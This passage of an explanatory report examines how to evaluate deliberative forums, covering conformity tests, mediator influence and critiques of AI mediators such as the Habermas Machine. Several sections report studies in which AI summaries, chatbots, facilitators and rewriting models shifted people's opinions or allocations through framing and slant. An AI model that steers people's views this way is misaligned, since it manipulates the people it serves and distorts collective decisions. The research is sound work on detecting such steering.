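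Calculating τ separately within each room would show whether the reshuffling took place within rooms or between them. In the example, τ would be 1 in both rooms, so all the reshuffling took place between them. People in the survey-only arm have no rooms, so for a fair comparison the evaluator should sort them at random into imaginary rooms of the same size. If deliberators show more mixing than the survey-only arm across the whole sample but not within rooms, the likely cause is a difference between rooms, such as the prevailing opinion or an argument raised in only some of them. The imaginary rooms also provide the baseline that the homogenisation score lacks.

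If deliberators also show more mixing within rooms, an even drift toward the room's average cannot be the whole explanation. Conformity still could be, because some people yield more easily than others. If three people in a room start at 2, 4 and 8, and the first moves to 7 while the second stays at 4, those two change places.

A high τ does not rule out learning either. If the clerk's clause raises everyone's support by two points, τ is still 1, even though the evidence caused the whole change. So τ is most useful for showing that people did not all move together.

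The test is also harder to run when participants change rooms between sessions. Participants in the Meta forums joined up to four sessions, and the platform assigned rooms at the start of each, so a person may have been in more than one room. An organiser who wants to run this test should keep the same people together throughout, or survey them after each session.

### What people said in the discussion

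Transcripts can show whether opinions followed the reasons people gave. Goyal and colleagues analysed Shaping Our Future, a 2021 event for people at 38 American colleges and universities. Its 116 groups discussed eight proposals, such as electing the president by national popular vote. Language models from OpenAI scored 6,232 statements on whether the speaker supported the proposal, whether they gave examples or anecdotes (justification), and whether the statement introduced a new idea (novelty).

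Groups moved toward the side their members had argued for. On a scale from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support), each extra point in a group's average went with a rise of 1.60 points in its opinion, which was measured from 0 to 10. The link was stronger where speakers justified what they said, and one extra point of justification on a five-point scale increased that rise to about 2.07 points. Novelty made no significant difference.

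The link with support alone is what conformity would produce, since people surrounded by supporters became more supportive. The link with justification fits persuasion better, because someone who only follows the majority should not be swayed by whether speakers give examples. But a speaker who gives a good example may also seem more confident or likeable, and the scoring did not check whether the examples were true or relevant. The null result for novelty is also uncertain, because its margin of error is so wide that novelty could matter almost as much as justification appears to.

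Goyal and colleagues caution that none of this establishes a cause. People may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly. To reduce this problem, they looked separately at people who had said nothing about a proposal, on average 28 per cent of a group. These listeners also moved toward the side that others had argued for, by 1.19 points, and justification again strengthened the link. Because people were assigned to rooms at random, this is fairly good evidence that something in the room influenced the listeners, though it could have been the arguments or the mood. The event had no control group. The scoring of support is also rough, since all four human raters agreed on only 15 of 40 statements, although the model matched their consensus at least as well as individual raters did.

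Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, traced who spoke to whom in an online deliberative poll from January 2004, in which 264 people in 15 groups could hear but not see one another. When participants addressed a particular person, about three quarters of their statements had a reasonably developed justification, compared with 41 per cent of statements to the whole group. On all four issues he examined, people moved 0.21 to 0.34 points in a liberal direction, on a five-point scale, for each justified statement that a more liberal member had addressed to them. Justified statements from more conservative members had a smaller effect in the other direction on three of the four issues. Gains in knowledge did not predict changes of opinion.

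Westwood's data are not strong enough to support his conclusion that persuasion between individuals drives most opinion change, and more of it than learning does. The most conservative person in a group can only hear from people who are more liberal, and chance alone would tend to bring that person's next answer back toward the middle. Westwood's analysis includes each person's distance from the group's median but not which side of it they started on, so some of the apparent persuasion may be this movement toward the middle. He also counted only justified statements, so we can't tell whether unjustified ones would have worked as well. Being singled out in front of fifteen people is also a form of pressure, even when the speaker has good reasons.

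Participants also chose whom to address, and they may have picked people who already seemed to be wavering. For this reason, *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* (2019), a study of a field experiment, calls randomisation the key to identifying persuasion. However, random assignment to rooms determines only whom participants hear, so they can still choose whom to answer.

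### Private ballots and delayed retests

The simplest check on conformity is to let people answer in secret, which greatly reduced errors in Asch's experiment. An organiser can randomly assign half the groups to finish with a show of hands and half with a secret ballot. If 80 per cent support the tax by show of hands and 65 per cent on paper, the 15-point gap is an estimate of how many people went along in public. Using different groups for the two votes is better than asking the same people twice, because someone who has just raised a hand may feel bound to write the same answer.

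A secret ballot cannot detect conformity when people have come to believe the group's view. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike after liberals talked with other liberals and conservatives with other conservatives. The participants may have heard mostly one side's arguments, or taken the others' agreement as a sign that they were right. Deliberative polls already use confidential questionnaires, so any conformity that remains in their results probably reflects views that participants sincerely hold.

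A private retest some weeks later can help, especially if the evaluator compares people who started with the same opinion but sat in different rooms. Suppose Dan and a stranger both rate the tax at 4. Dan's room is full of supporters and the stranger's is full of opponents, and by the end of the event Dan is at 7 and the stranger at 5. If many such pairs differ by two points, the other people in the room influenced their opinions. If both groups average 6 two months later, the room's influence has worn off but the event's overall effect has lasted, perhaps because everyone learned something from the same briefing. If the groups still average 7 and 5, a wish to please people they no longer see is unlikely to explain the difference.

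A gap can also close because people forget what they heard, so researchers should ask them at the retest which arguments they remember hearing in their own room and whether they still find those arguments convincing.

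## Testing whether the mediator steered the result

The mediator, like the participants, can sway a group. Mediators make choices before and during the meeting that affect what people conclude, sometimes without intending to.

In the neighbours' town, the organiser could ask whether "owners of empty houses should pay their share" instead of whether to tax second homes. The briefing could leave out the exemption for inherited houses. The evening could open with families who cannot find a home, so that Elif's worry about her late mother's flat sounds petty when she raises it. The chair could call on Ana, Bruno and Chloe before Dan. Whoever writes the summary could give Dan's objection a paragraph or half a sentence. Summaries by language models tend to under-represent minority positions, according to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025).

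Some steering is much cruder. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), Spada and Vreeland report that one of them saw moderators in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt, shout at and threaten residents who were discussing the city's budget.

Mediators usually differ from group to group, so their influence is easier to test than that of a question, briefing or running order that all the groups share. Comparing groups cannot show the effect of something they share, so the organiser would have to vary it at random, as the New Haven organisers did with the order of topics.

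### Random leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers picked discussion leaders at random from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials, and randomly assigned some of them to more than one group. Leaders therefore could not choose a sympathetic audience. If one leader's groups gave similar answers that differed from other groups' answers by more than chance would explain, the leader was the likely cause.

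Differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved in the direction the leaders favoured. However, the researchers recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the discussions, so the groups may have influenced the leaders. Spada and Vreeland find this unlikely, because the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. A larger gap is that nobody scripted what the leaders did, so they may have offered good arguments, relied on their standing in the community or called on people who agreed with them.

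Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no evidence that facilitators had influenced opinions in a deliberative poll in Tanzania on how to use the country's natural gas revenues. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight of the money and for limits on government borrowing. Deliberative polls use trained moderators who are supposed to stay neutral, while the leaders in São Tomé were public figures. That may explain the different results, but the two events also differed in many other ways.

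### Moderators who take sides

Spada and Vreeland controlled what the moderators said. In 2007, they had 107 students on a politics course at Yale discuss the course's requirements in 24 small groups, then vote by secret ballot. The votes were binding, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

Randomly chosen moderators read out three statements in favour of one option, at the beginning, middle and end of a 15-minute discussion. They also nodded when students agreed with that option and shook their heads when students disagreed. Neutral moderators read three statements that took no side.

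With a neutral moderator, 17 per cent of students voted for a long final paper over a set of short ones. A moderator who argued for the long paper raised that share by about 20 percentage points. In a second discussion, 94 per cent of students with a neutral moderator voted for a midterm and a final exam that covered only the later lectures. A moderator who argued for a single exam on the whole course lowered that share by about 20 points. Moderators who backed the popular option had less effect, but they had few students left to win over.

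These are large effects for three scripted statements, and they appeared in a secret ballot. But the statements combined an endorsement with an argument, so some students may have been persuaded by a good argument. Others may have assumed that the moderators, who were graduate students, knew what the professor wanted. The results are also less precise than Spada and Vreeland suggest, because their analysis treats the students' votes as independent, although students in the same group had just spent 15 minutes influencing one another.

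Spada and Vreeland also cite a 2009 study by Farrar and colleagues, which found no robust difference in opinions between groups with active and passive moderators. Those moderators did not express views, so an active style may be fairly harmless if the moderator does not take a side.

### Estimating the mediator's share

An organiser can run a similar test without asking anyone to be biased. Suppose the town has 12 discussion groups and four mediators, and randomly assigns three groups to each mediator. Afterwards, participants privately rate their support for the second-home tax from 0 to 100.

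| Mediator | Average support in each group | Mediator's average |
|---|---|---|
| Farid | 46, 52, 58 | 52 |
| Greta | 50, 58, 66 | 58 |
| Hugo | 56, 60, 64 | 60 |
| Iris | 62, 70, 78 | 70 |

The overall average is 60, and the mediators' averages differ from it by −8, −2, 0 and 10. The evaluator squares these differences, adds them up and multiplies the total by three, because each mediator ran three groups. This gives 504. The squared differences between each group and its own mediator's average add up to 360. The mediators' raw share of the variation is therefore 504/(504 + 360), or 58 per cent.

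The raw share overstates the mediators' influence, because groups differ by chance and those differences rarely cancel out across three groups. If the mediators made no difference, their expected share would still be (4 − 1)/(12 − 1), or 27 per cent. With 20 mediators running three groups each, it would be 32 per cent. The São Tomé figure of more than a third is therefore hard to judge without the share that chance would produce for that number of leaders and groups. This objection applies less to the finding that opinions moved toward the leaders' own preferences.

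To correct for chance, the evaluator divides 504 by 3 (one less than the number of mediators) to get 168, and 360 by 8 (the number of groups minus the number of mediators) to get 45. The variance due to mediators is (168 − 45)/3 = 41, where 3 is the number of groups per mediator. The variance among groups with the same mediator is 45, so the corrected share is 41/(41 + 45), or 48 per cent.

Even this could be due to chance. By an F-test, the standard test for differences between several averages, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6 per cent of the time. If each mediator had run six groups instead of three, and every result in the table had occurred twice, the figure would be below 0.1 per cent. The number of groups per mediator matters more here than the number of people in each group.

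The evaluator should also report the differences in points, since 48 per cent of a tiny variation would not matter. Here Iris's groups ended 18 points above Farid's, which could easily decide a vote. But that does not prove Iris was biased. She may have been the only mediator who read out the exemption for inherited houses, in which case Farid's groups were the ones missing relevant information. The transcripts should show whether she was.

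The test also misses any lean shared by all four mediators. An organiser can detect a shared lean by leaving some groups without a mediator, or by scripting mediators to argue for opposite sides, as Spada and Vreeland did.

### Giving several AI models the same opinions

Farid and Iris cannot both lead the same discussion from the same starting point, but several AI mediators can process the same written opinions. The evaluator might take 30 sets of opinions about the tax and run each set several times through every combination of model and prompt. People who do not know which model wrote which text then rate how favourable each text is to the tax. The evaluator can then do the same calculation as for Farid and his colleagues, using the repeated runs to estimate how much a single model's results vary by chance. The ratings can also show whether a model favours one side within the group. For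 example, Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine gave minority views too much weight after processing participants' critiques.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on social media posts. They told nine models from five families to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted the texts in a consistent direction on at least some topics, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

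The models mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because they had learned from much the same internet text. If an organiser compares several models and finds no difference, the models may therefore just share a bias. The organiser should also compare the rewritten texts with the originals. Asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute, because that opinion correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of its edits. For example, the models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism but tended to make people's posts about it less favourable.

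A small bias can build up if people keep reading one another through the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this mathematically. In their simplest version, the model turns an opinion x into

mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the position the model pulls toward and m is the weight it leaves on the original. People then average their own starting opinion with the edited opinions they read. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the model pulls toward 0.8 with m = 0.9, and people give their starting opinion a weight of 0.2. The first edit moves an opinion from 0.5 to 0.53, but after many rounds everyone settles at about 0.59. A test of a single edit would have found only a third of the eventual shift. Real people may stop listening or notice the slant, so the model is better at showing how a bias could grow than at predicting how far it will.

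Slanted texts do not necessarily change anyone's mind, so the organiser also needs to randomly assign live groups to different AI mediators. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, with 879 people in groups of three. The groups had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and their answers determined where a real $7,200 went. One experiment compared three AI models with the same prompt. The other used one model and compared groups with no facilitator to groups whose facilitator was prompted to focus either on summarising or on correcting problems such as premature agreement.

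The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but they changed some of the allocations. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-correcting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made participants' unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. They had not planned to compare allocations charity by charity, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference. The result would survive a correction for 18 comparisons, but it needs repeating.

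Participants preferred having a facilitator and reported more trust in the process, even though the facilitators were shifting the money. Many also said the AI made the discussion more inclusive, although it did not make the number of contributions more equal. A satisfaction survey therefore cannot replace comparing the results.

### AI summaries and chatbots with a slant

Other experiments deliberately slanted the AI's output and then measured people's opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on publicly debated issues, with an AI summary that emphasised benefits, one that emphasised harms, or no summary. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one moved toward its position in both their attitudes and their support for policies.

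A summary can sway readers without making false statements. According to PsyPost, researchers at Yale asked people to read about obscure historical events in either a Wikipedia entry or a summary by the AI model GPT-4o. The model wrote some summaries with a liberal slant, some with a conservative slant and some with no instruction to take a side. All were accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that even summaries not meant to persuade influenced readers' opinions. Fact-checking an AI mediator's summary would therefore not detect this kind of steering.

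Conversation may have a similar effect. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that disagreed with people, agreed with them or gave both sides. In the study of 83 people, 59 per cent of those who talked to the disagreeing chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 33 per cent for the agreeing one and 31 per cent for the balanced one. Each group had fewer than 30 people. The researchers identified changes of opinion from the chat logs, so some people counted as changing their opinion may have conceded a point just to end the argument.

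In all three experiments, people read or chatted on their own. A group might resist a slanted summary, because members can object if it misrepresents them, or the group might spread the slant to people who never read the summary closely. Testing this would require a version of the Yale classroom experiment with AI mediators instructed to favour opposite sides.

### Polling during the event

Surveys between phases, like those of the Queensland and Scottish juries, can also help to show when steering occurred. In February 2026, the British innovation foundation Nesta helped bring together 72 members of the public to consider six reforms to the funding of political parties. Nesta's *What actually changes people's minds in a deliberation?* reports that participants divided ten points among the reforms three times. The proposal for more public funding received 13 per cent of the points after participants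 learned how the current system works, 14 per cent after they watched expert videos and talked in small groups, and 22 per cent after they learned how Ireland, South Australia and the United States fund their parties.

Nesta concludes that the foreign examples caused almost all of the change. The timing is consistent with this, but everyone went through the stages in the same order, as the jurors did, and Nesta had no comparison group. Some participants may have needed time to absorb the earlier discussion, or panel conditioning may have contributed. The examples might also have had little effect on people who had not seen the expert videos first.

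Even if the examples caused the rise, we cannot tell from the polling whether they informed participants or steered them. Participants took South Australia, which bans private donations and funds parties according to their votes, as proof that public funding could work, and the United States as a warning. Someone chose those three countries, and a country where public funding had gone badly might have moved participants the other way. Nesta could have tested this by giving randomly chosen groups different examples. It could also have tested the effect of timing by letting some groups continue their discussion before seeing any examples.

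Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, show how much a comparison group adds. They surveyed 1,173 Americans before and after a seven-minute task, and again after a discussion in groups of three. They randomly assigned one of three tasks: talking through a policy with an AI chatbot that asked questions without taking sides, writing answers to similar questions alone, or watching an irrelevant video.

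| Average change on a seven-point scale | AI chatbot | Writing alone | Irrelevant video |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| From start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Between the first two surveys, 17 per cent of the people who watched a video unrelated to the policy changed their answer. The chatbot therefore does not account for all of the 30 per cent who changed their answer after using it. Both figures include changes in either direction.

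By the end, all three groups had moved about equally far, and the direction of the change did not differ between them. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot mainly led people to reconsider earlier and did not systematically steer them. That is a reasonable reading of the averages for this chatbot, which had instructions to stay neutral. But the averages would not rule out a chatbot that pushed some people toward a policy and others away from it.

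## How AI-drafted consensus statements were judged

The Habermas Machine writes the text that the group votes on, so its wording can affect the result much more directly than that of the chatbot Li and colleagues tested, which only asked questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran the original experiment on it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built it on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 that has long been surpassed, so their results are a poor guide to how well AI can write today. But the question of why people came to agree does not depend on the model.

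### The model that came before

The Habermas Machine grew out of earlier work at DeepMind by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked small groups to write opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits, then trained Chinchilla to draft statements that the whole group would accept. Participants preferred these statements to those from versions of Chinchilla without this training more than 70 per cent of the time. They also preferred the best of the statements to the best opinion from another group member 65 per cent of the time. This second comparison was easy to win because the other members had not been trying to write something the group would accept.

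Members of a group started on different sides of the question about half the time. In 40.8 per cent of those cases, every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the model's statements. But people can accept the same statement and still disagree about the question. In one group, two people thought most speed limits were fine and a third wanted them lowered. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate, but that the country needed stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of speeding. All three could accept that statement and still vote differently on lowering the limits.

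Bakker and colleagues also checked whether the model was only writing statements that anybody would like. For some drafts, they left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group. Those members agreed with the result less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the model was making some use of what people had written. The researchers say they do not know exactly why people preferred its statements, which may also have been better written.

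### How the machine picks a statement

In the 2024 study, groups of about five people discussed three questions in an hour. For each question, they had five minutes to write their opinions, which averaged 65 words. One model drafted 16 candidate statements, a smaller model predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picked a winner. The system repeated this to produce several winners. Participants ranked these, and the same rule picked the group's favourite. They then wrote critiques, ranked the revised statements, and chose between the best revised statement and the best initial one.

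Participants never talk to one another. Professional mediators call this a caucus, in which they meet each side privately before they propose anything.

The smaller model gives every statement a score for each person. The researchers fitted the scores to participants' past rankings with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If Dan's scores for statements A and B are a and b, the chance that he prefers A is

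eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, it is 73 per cent.

The choice of voting rule matters because a language model often drafts several versions of the same idea. Suppose it writes three nearly identical statements in favour of the second-home tax and one against. Ana, Bruno and Chloe each rank a different one of the three first, while Dan and Elif both rank the opposing statement first. If only first choices counted, the opposing statement would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Each of the three statements in favour beats the opposing statement by 3–2, so one of them wins. The method also breaks the cycles that Condorcet described.

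Bakker and colleagues' earlier system instead averaged people's predicted levels of agreement. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that averaging favours people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. They also report that the simulated election contributed more to participants' endorsement than any other part of the system.

### Who judged the statements

| Judges | What they compared | Result |
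|---|---|---|
| Group members | The AI's statement and a human mediator's | They preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| 155 outside raters | The AI's statements and human mediators' | They found the AI's clearer and more informative, but no different on fairness or inclusion of the minority view |
| Group members | The AI's revised statement and its initial one | They preferred the revised one 64–68% of the time |
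| Group members | Revised statements written with and without their critiques | They ranked the ones written with critiques higher |

To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement their group liked best. Neither the mediators nor the AI received critiques, so only first drafts were compared. The AI beat these amateur mediators by a modest margin, winning about 56% of the comparisons. Professional mediators might have beaten it, though a current model would probably also do better than Chinchilla did.

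Participants agreed more with the AI's statements than with the mediators', even after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Length gave the AI a small advantage, because its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and participants tended to favour longer ones.

The outside raters, who judged the statements on nine qualities, also found the AI's statements less illogical, better at capturing the majority's perspective and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. These three differences are only just significant and, unlike the result for clarity and informativeness, would not remain so after a strict correction for nine comparisons.

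In their paper's opening summary, the researchers list perceived fairness among the qualities on which outside raters scored the AI higher, but their detailed results show no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, repeats the claim about fairness. It also describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample of the UK, although only 200 belonged to one.

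### Whether the critiques improved the statements

Participants might prefer a revised statement because they see it last, or because they have put work into improving it. To control for both, the researchers had 245 new participants write critiques as usual, then rank statements from a system that had received the critiques and from one that had not. Participants saw both kinds of statement at the same stage, after making the same effort. They ranked the statements based on critiques higher, and this result held after the researchers accounted for length.

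This is the best control in the study. It shows that the critiques made the statements more acceptable because of what participants wrote, not only because writing them took effort. But it tested which statement people liked, so it cannot explain why they changed their positions on the issue.

### Working out group agreement

Before the first question and after the last, participants rated how far they agreed with a plain position on each issue, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers turned these ratings into a group agreement index:

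group agreement = the gap, in percentage points, between the share who agree and the share who disagree

When the neighbours split 3–2 over the second-home tax, 60 per cent agree and 40 per cent disagree, so the index is 20. If Elif changes from no to yes, the split is 4–1 and the index is 60. If Dan also changes to yes, the index reaches 100. If Elif instead moves only to neutral and Dan still disagrees, the split is 3–1 with one person undecided, and the index is 40.

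Across the three main cohorts (1,692 participants), the index rose by about eight points. When one person in a group of five switches to the majority side, the index rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups, or one person in 25.

The study also reports that, in one cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. This increase sounds more impressive than the 8.6-point rise in the cohort's average index, but it largely reflects the same change. If each of the extra 15.8 per cent of groups had gone from 4–1 to 5–0, those groups alone would have raised the average index by 6.3 points.

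The index can miss large changes in opinion. If a group goes from 4–1 in favour to 4–1 against, its score stays at 60, although at least three people have changed sides. If everyone moves from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", the score stays at 100. Evaluators who use the index should therefore also report gross change and the variance of the ratings.

Participants' own accounts suggest that many accepted the wording without changing their view. They reported no change after 60.3 per cent of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group after 30.1 per cent. Yet after 66.6 per cent of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than the opinion they had written themselves. So in at least a quarter of rounds, a participant reported no change of view but preferred the AI-drafted statement to their own. Himmelroos and Christensen's results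 are a reason to treat these self-reports with caution, since people often fail to notice that their opinions have moved.

### The groups that only read opinions

Participants might have converged simply because they learned what the others thought. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions with no group statement. Their index fell by half a point, which is well within the range of chance. The researchers also tested whether the change differed between these groups and the AI-mediated ones, and it did. This is the right test, and O'Malley and colleagues mostly did not run it on their Irish data.

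The comparison makes it unlikely that the convergence came simply from answering the same survey twice or from seeing a few paragraphs from other people. But besides having a mediator, the AI-mediated groups wrote critiques, which gave them another chance to think about the issue. The study would have been stronger with an arm in which people wrote critiques of one another's opinions. The researchers also recruited the people who only read opinions as a separate cohort, so differences in who took part, or when, may have contributed to the result.

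The groups with a human mediator help test, in part, whether the machine itself mattered. Participants' positions converged to a similar extent in rounds where they preferred the human's statement, so the researchers suggest that the convergence may come from this kind of mediation in general rather than from AI specifically. That is plausible, but participants in those rounds had also read the machine's statement. The researchers also selected the rounds by their outcome, and a group that finds a statement it likes may have been closer to agreement from the start.

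### The test for slant

In April and May 2023, the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. After deliberation, opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions. The share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions also shifted toward national pride, a higher minimum wage and reaching net zero, but the evidence for these shifts was weaker. Opinions on Brexit did not move.

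People across the country may tend to reach these conclusions after reflection, or the machine's statements may have been biased toward them in every group. To find out, Tessler and colleagues used another language model to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They did the same for a plain statement of agreement and a plain statement of disagreement on each question, and used the line between those two points as a scale for placing every opinion and group statement.

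They then gave each group a bias score, which is the share of its statements that fell on the "agree" side of its median opinion. If the neighbours' opinions are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.7, so a statement at 0.75 leans toward "agree" and one at 0.65 does not. If three of a group's four statements lean toward "agree", its bias score is 0.75.

Groups with higher bias scores did not move significantly further toward "agree". The researchers conclude that a bias in the model does not explain the shifts, but the data are too imprecise to support this. The estimated effect was 0.11 (standard error 0.07). If both measures run from 0 to 1, as they appear to, the share of people moving toward "agree" would be 11 percentage points higher in a group whose statements all leaned that way than in a group whose statements all leaned the other way. The margin of error is about 14 points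 either way, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 25 points, which is more than the biggest shifts in the assembly (15 points).

The scale is also imprecise. People's places on it accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in the positions they reported, and random error in a measure usually makes a real relationship look weaker. The bias score is the same for a slight lean as for a strong one, and it would probably miss a change of framing, such as calling the tax "a contribution from empty houses". Because the test compares groups, it would also miss a slant that affected all of them equally.

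### What the study did not measure

Participants received no briefing and heard no experts, even in the virtual assembly, so any evidence had to come from them or from the model. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if all five neighbours wrongly believe that the tax applies to inherited houses, its statement may repeat the mistake. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that the design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of the information. They add that participants often reported learning about the issue. Nobody tested participants' factual knowledge before or after, however, so the study cannot show whether they learned anything or how much of the convergence was driven by evidence.

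The human mediators could not revise their drafts. Groups preferred the AI's second draft to its first about two thirds of the time, and a human mediator who read the same critiques might have improved their own draft as much. The study shows that the AI wrote somewhat better first drafts than amateurs, but not that the full AI procedure works better than the same procedure with a person in charge.

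The researchers also gave the final survey right after the last question, so they did not measure whether any change in opinion lasted. In America in One Room, opinions on the 26 polarised proposals shifted after a long weekend of discussion, but the shift had mostly faded ten months later. The effect of fifteen minutes with a group statement may well be shorter.

### Good mediation or a persuasive text

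Suppose Dan reads what the other four neighbours wrote about the tax and still opposes it. He then reads a statement that begins "We believe", and by the end of the hour he supports the tax.

Good mediation may have changed Dan's mind. The statement included both his worry about inherited houses and Ana's worry about families who cannot find a home, and it proposed an exemption that would satisfy both. None of the five had thought of this compromise, so Dan could not have found it in their individual opinions.

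But Dan may also have deferred to the statement because it seemed authoritative. It was fluent and written in the name of the whole group. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had produced the statements, so Dan may have assumed this one was neutral. He could have taken it as a sign of what the others now thought, or as the judgement of something better informed than his neighbours. A few short, conflicting paragraphs by ordinary people don't have the same authority.

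Both explanations predict the study's finding that people converged when they used the AI but not when they only read opinions. Tessler and colleagues also found that people who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further toward the others' starting positions. They think a good statement of common ground allowed these people to shift. But someone who defers to the text, or who is simply easy to persuade, would also endorse it and move.

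Fear of disapproval is a less likely cause, because participants wrote and rated everything in private. According to the 2026 paper, they also said they had almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. However, people who trust a text because it seems neutral would not describe that trust as pressure.

Other experiments give mixed evidence. Bakker and colleagues found that people agreed less with a statement when the model generated it without their opinions, which suggests that the statement's content mattered, not just its authority. But they did not test whether leaving out those opinions affected how far people moved on the issue. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave people in divisive online conversations an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, but participants'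 policy positions did not change. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) contrasts this with the convergence that the Habermas Machine produced. AI involvement alone is evidently not enough to move people, but the assistant never wrote a joint statement, so the results fit both explanations.

People can also drift toward a model's wording when no political arguments are involved. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes a game in which players wrote descriptions, then saw a partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. AI agents adapted to the way people wrote when the agents made up an eighth of the group, but people adapted to the agents when the agents were a large majority. Participants in the Habermas Machine study read text by the model but nothing written by the rest of their group, which is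 closer to the case where agents were the majority. However, adopting a partner's phrasing in a game is a much smaller change than changing one's mind about prisons.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could show one group a statement the machine had written for another group that answered the same question, and present it as based on the first group's opinions. If people moved toward it as much as toward a statement that was based on their opinions, the authority of the text would be the better explanation. If they moved much less, good mediation would be the better explanation.

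### Critics and replies

Two critiques focus on trust in the machine. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science*, argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, and may have misunderstood its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra calls for a test of whether people judge identical statements differently when they are attributed to a machine rather than a human mediator. Researchers could easily do this by randomly assigning the label.

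Sætra also objects that the researchers measured agreement but not respect, trust or empathy between participants. The machine may therefore, he argues, have produced "a linguistic compromise" without addressing the underlying tensions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes from several critiques that endorsement is not a sufficient measure of quality and that participants must be able to trace and contest how the system represents them.

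Others object to the goal of consensus. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a generator of consensus can produce. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design puts too much weight on agreement and reduces participation to writing and rating opinions in private. He also points out that a language model generated the questions, so the AI helped set the agenda. The researchers did review the questions before using them. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to the wider hope that technology will repair democracy. Spang and Coeckelbergh make a further objection in the title of their response to *Science*, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. The simulated election gives everyone an equal vote, although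 Elif, who lives on the rent from her late mother's flat, has much more to lose from the tax than Bruno does.

According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), Jürgen Habermas also objected, telling the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name apparently served to promote their work. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project.

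The researchers have conceded some of this. At a February 2025 event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative", said opinions on deeply entrenched issues had hardly changed, and suggested combining AI with traditional discussion. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues accept that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy, and say it remains to be seen whether a good proposal needs these qualities.

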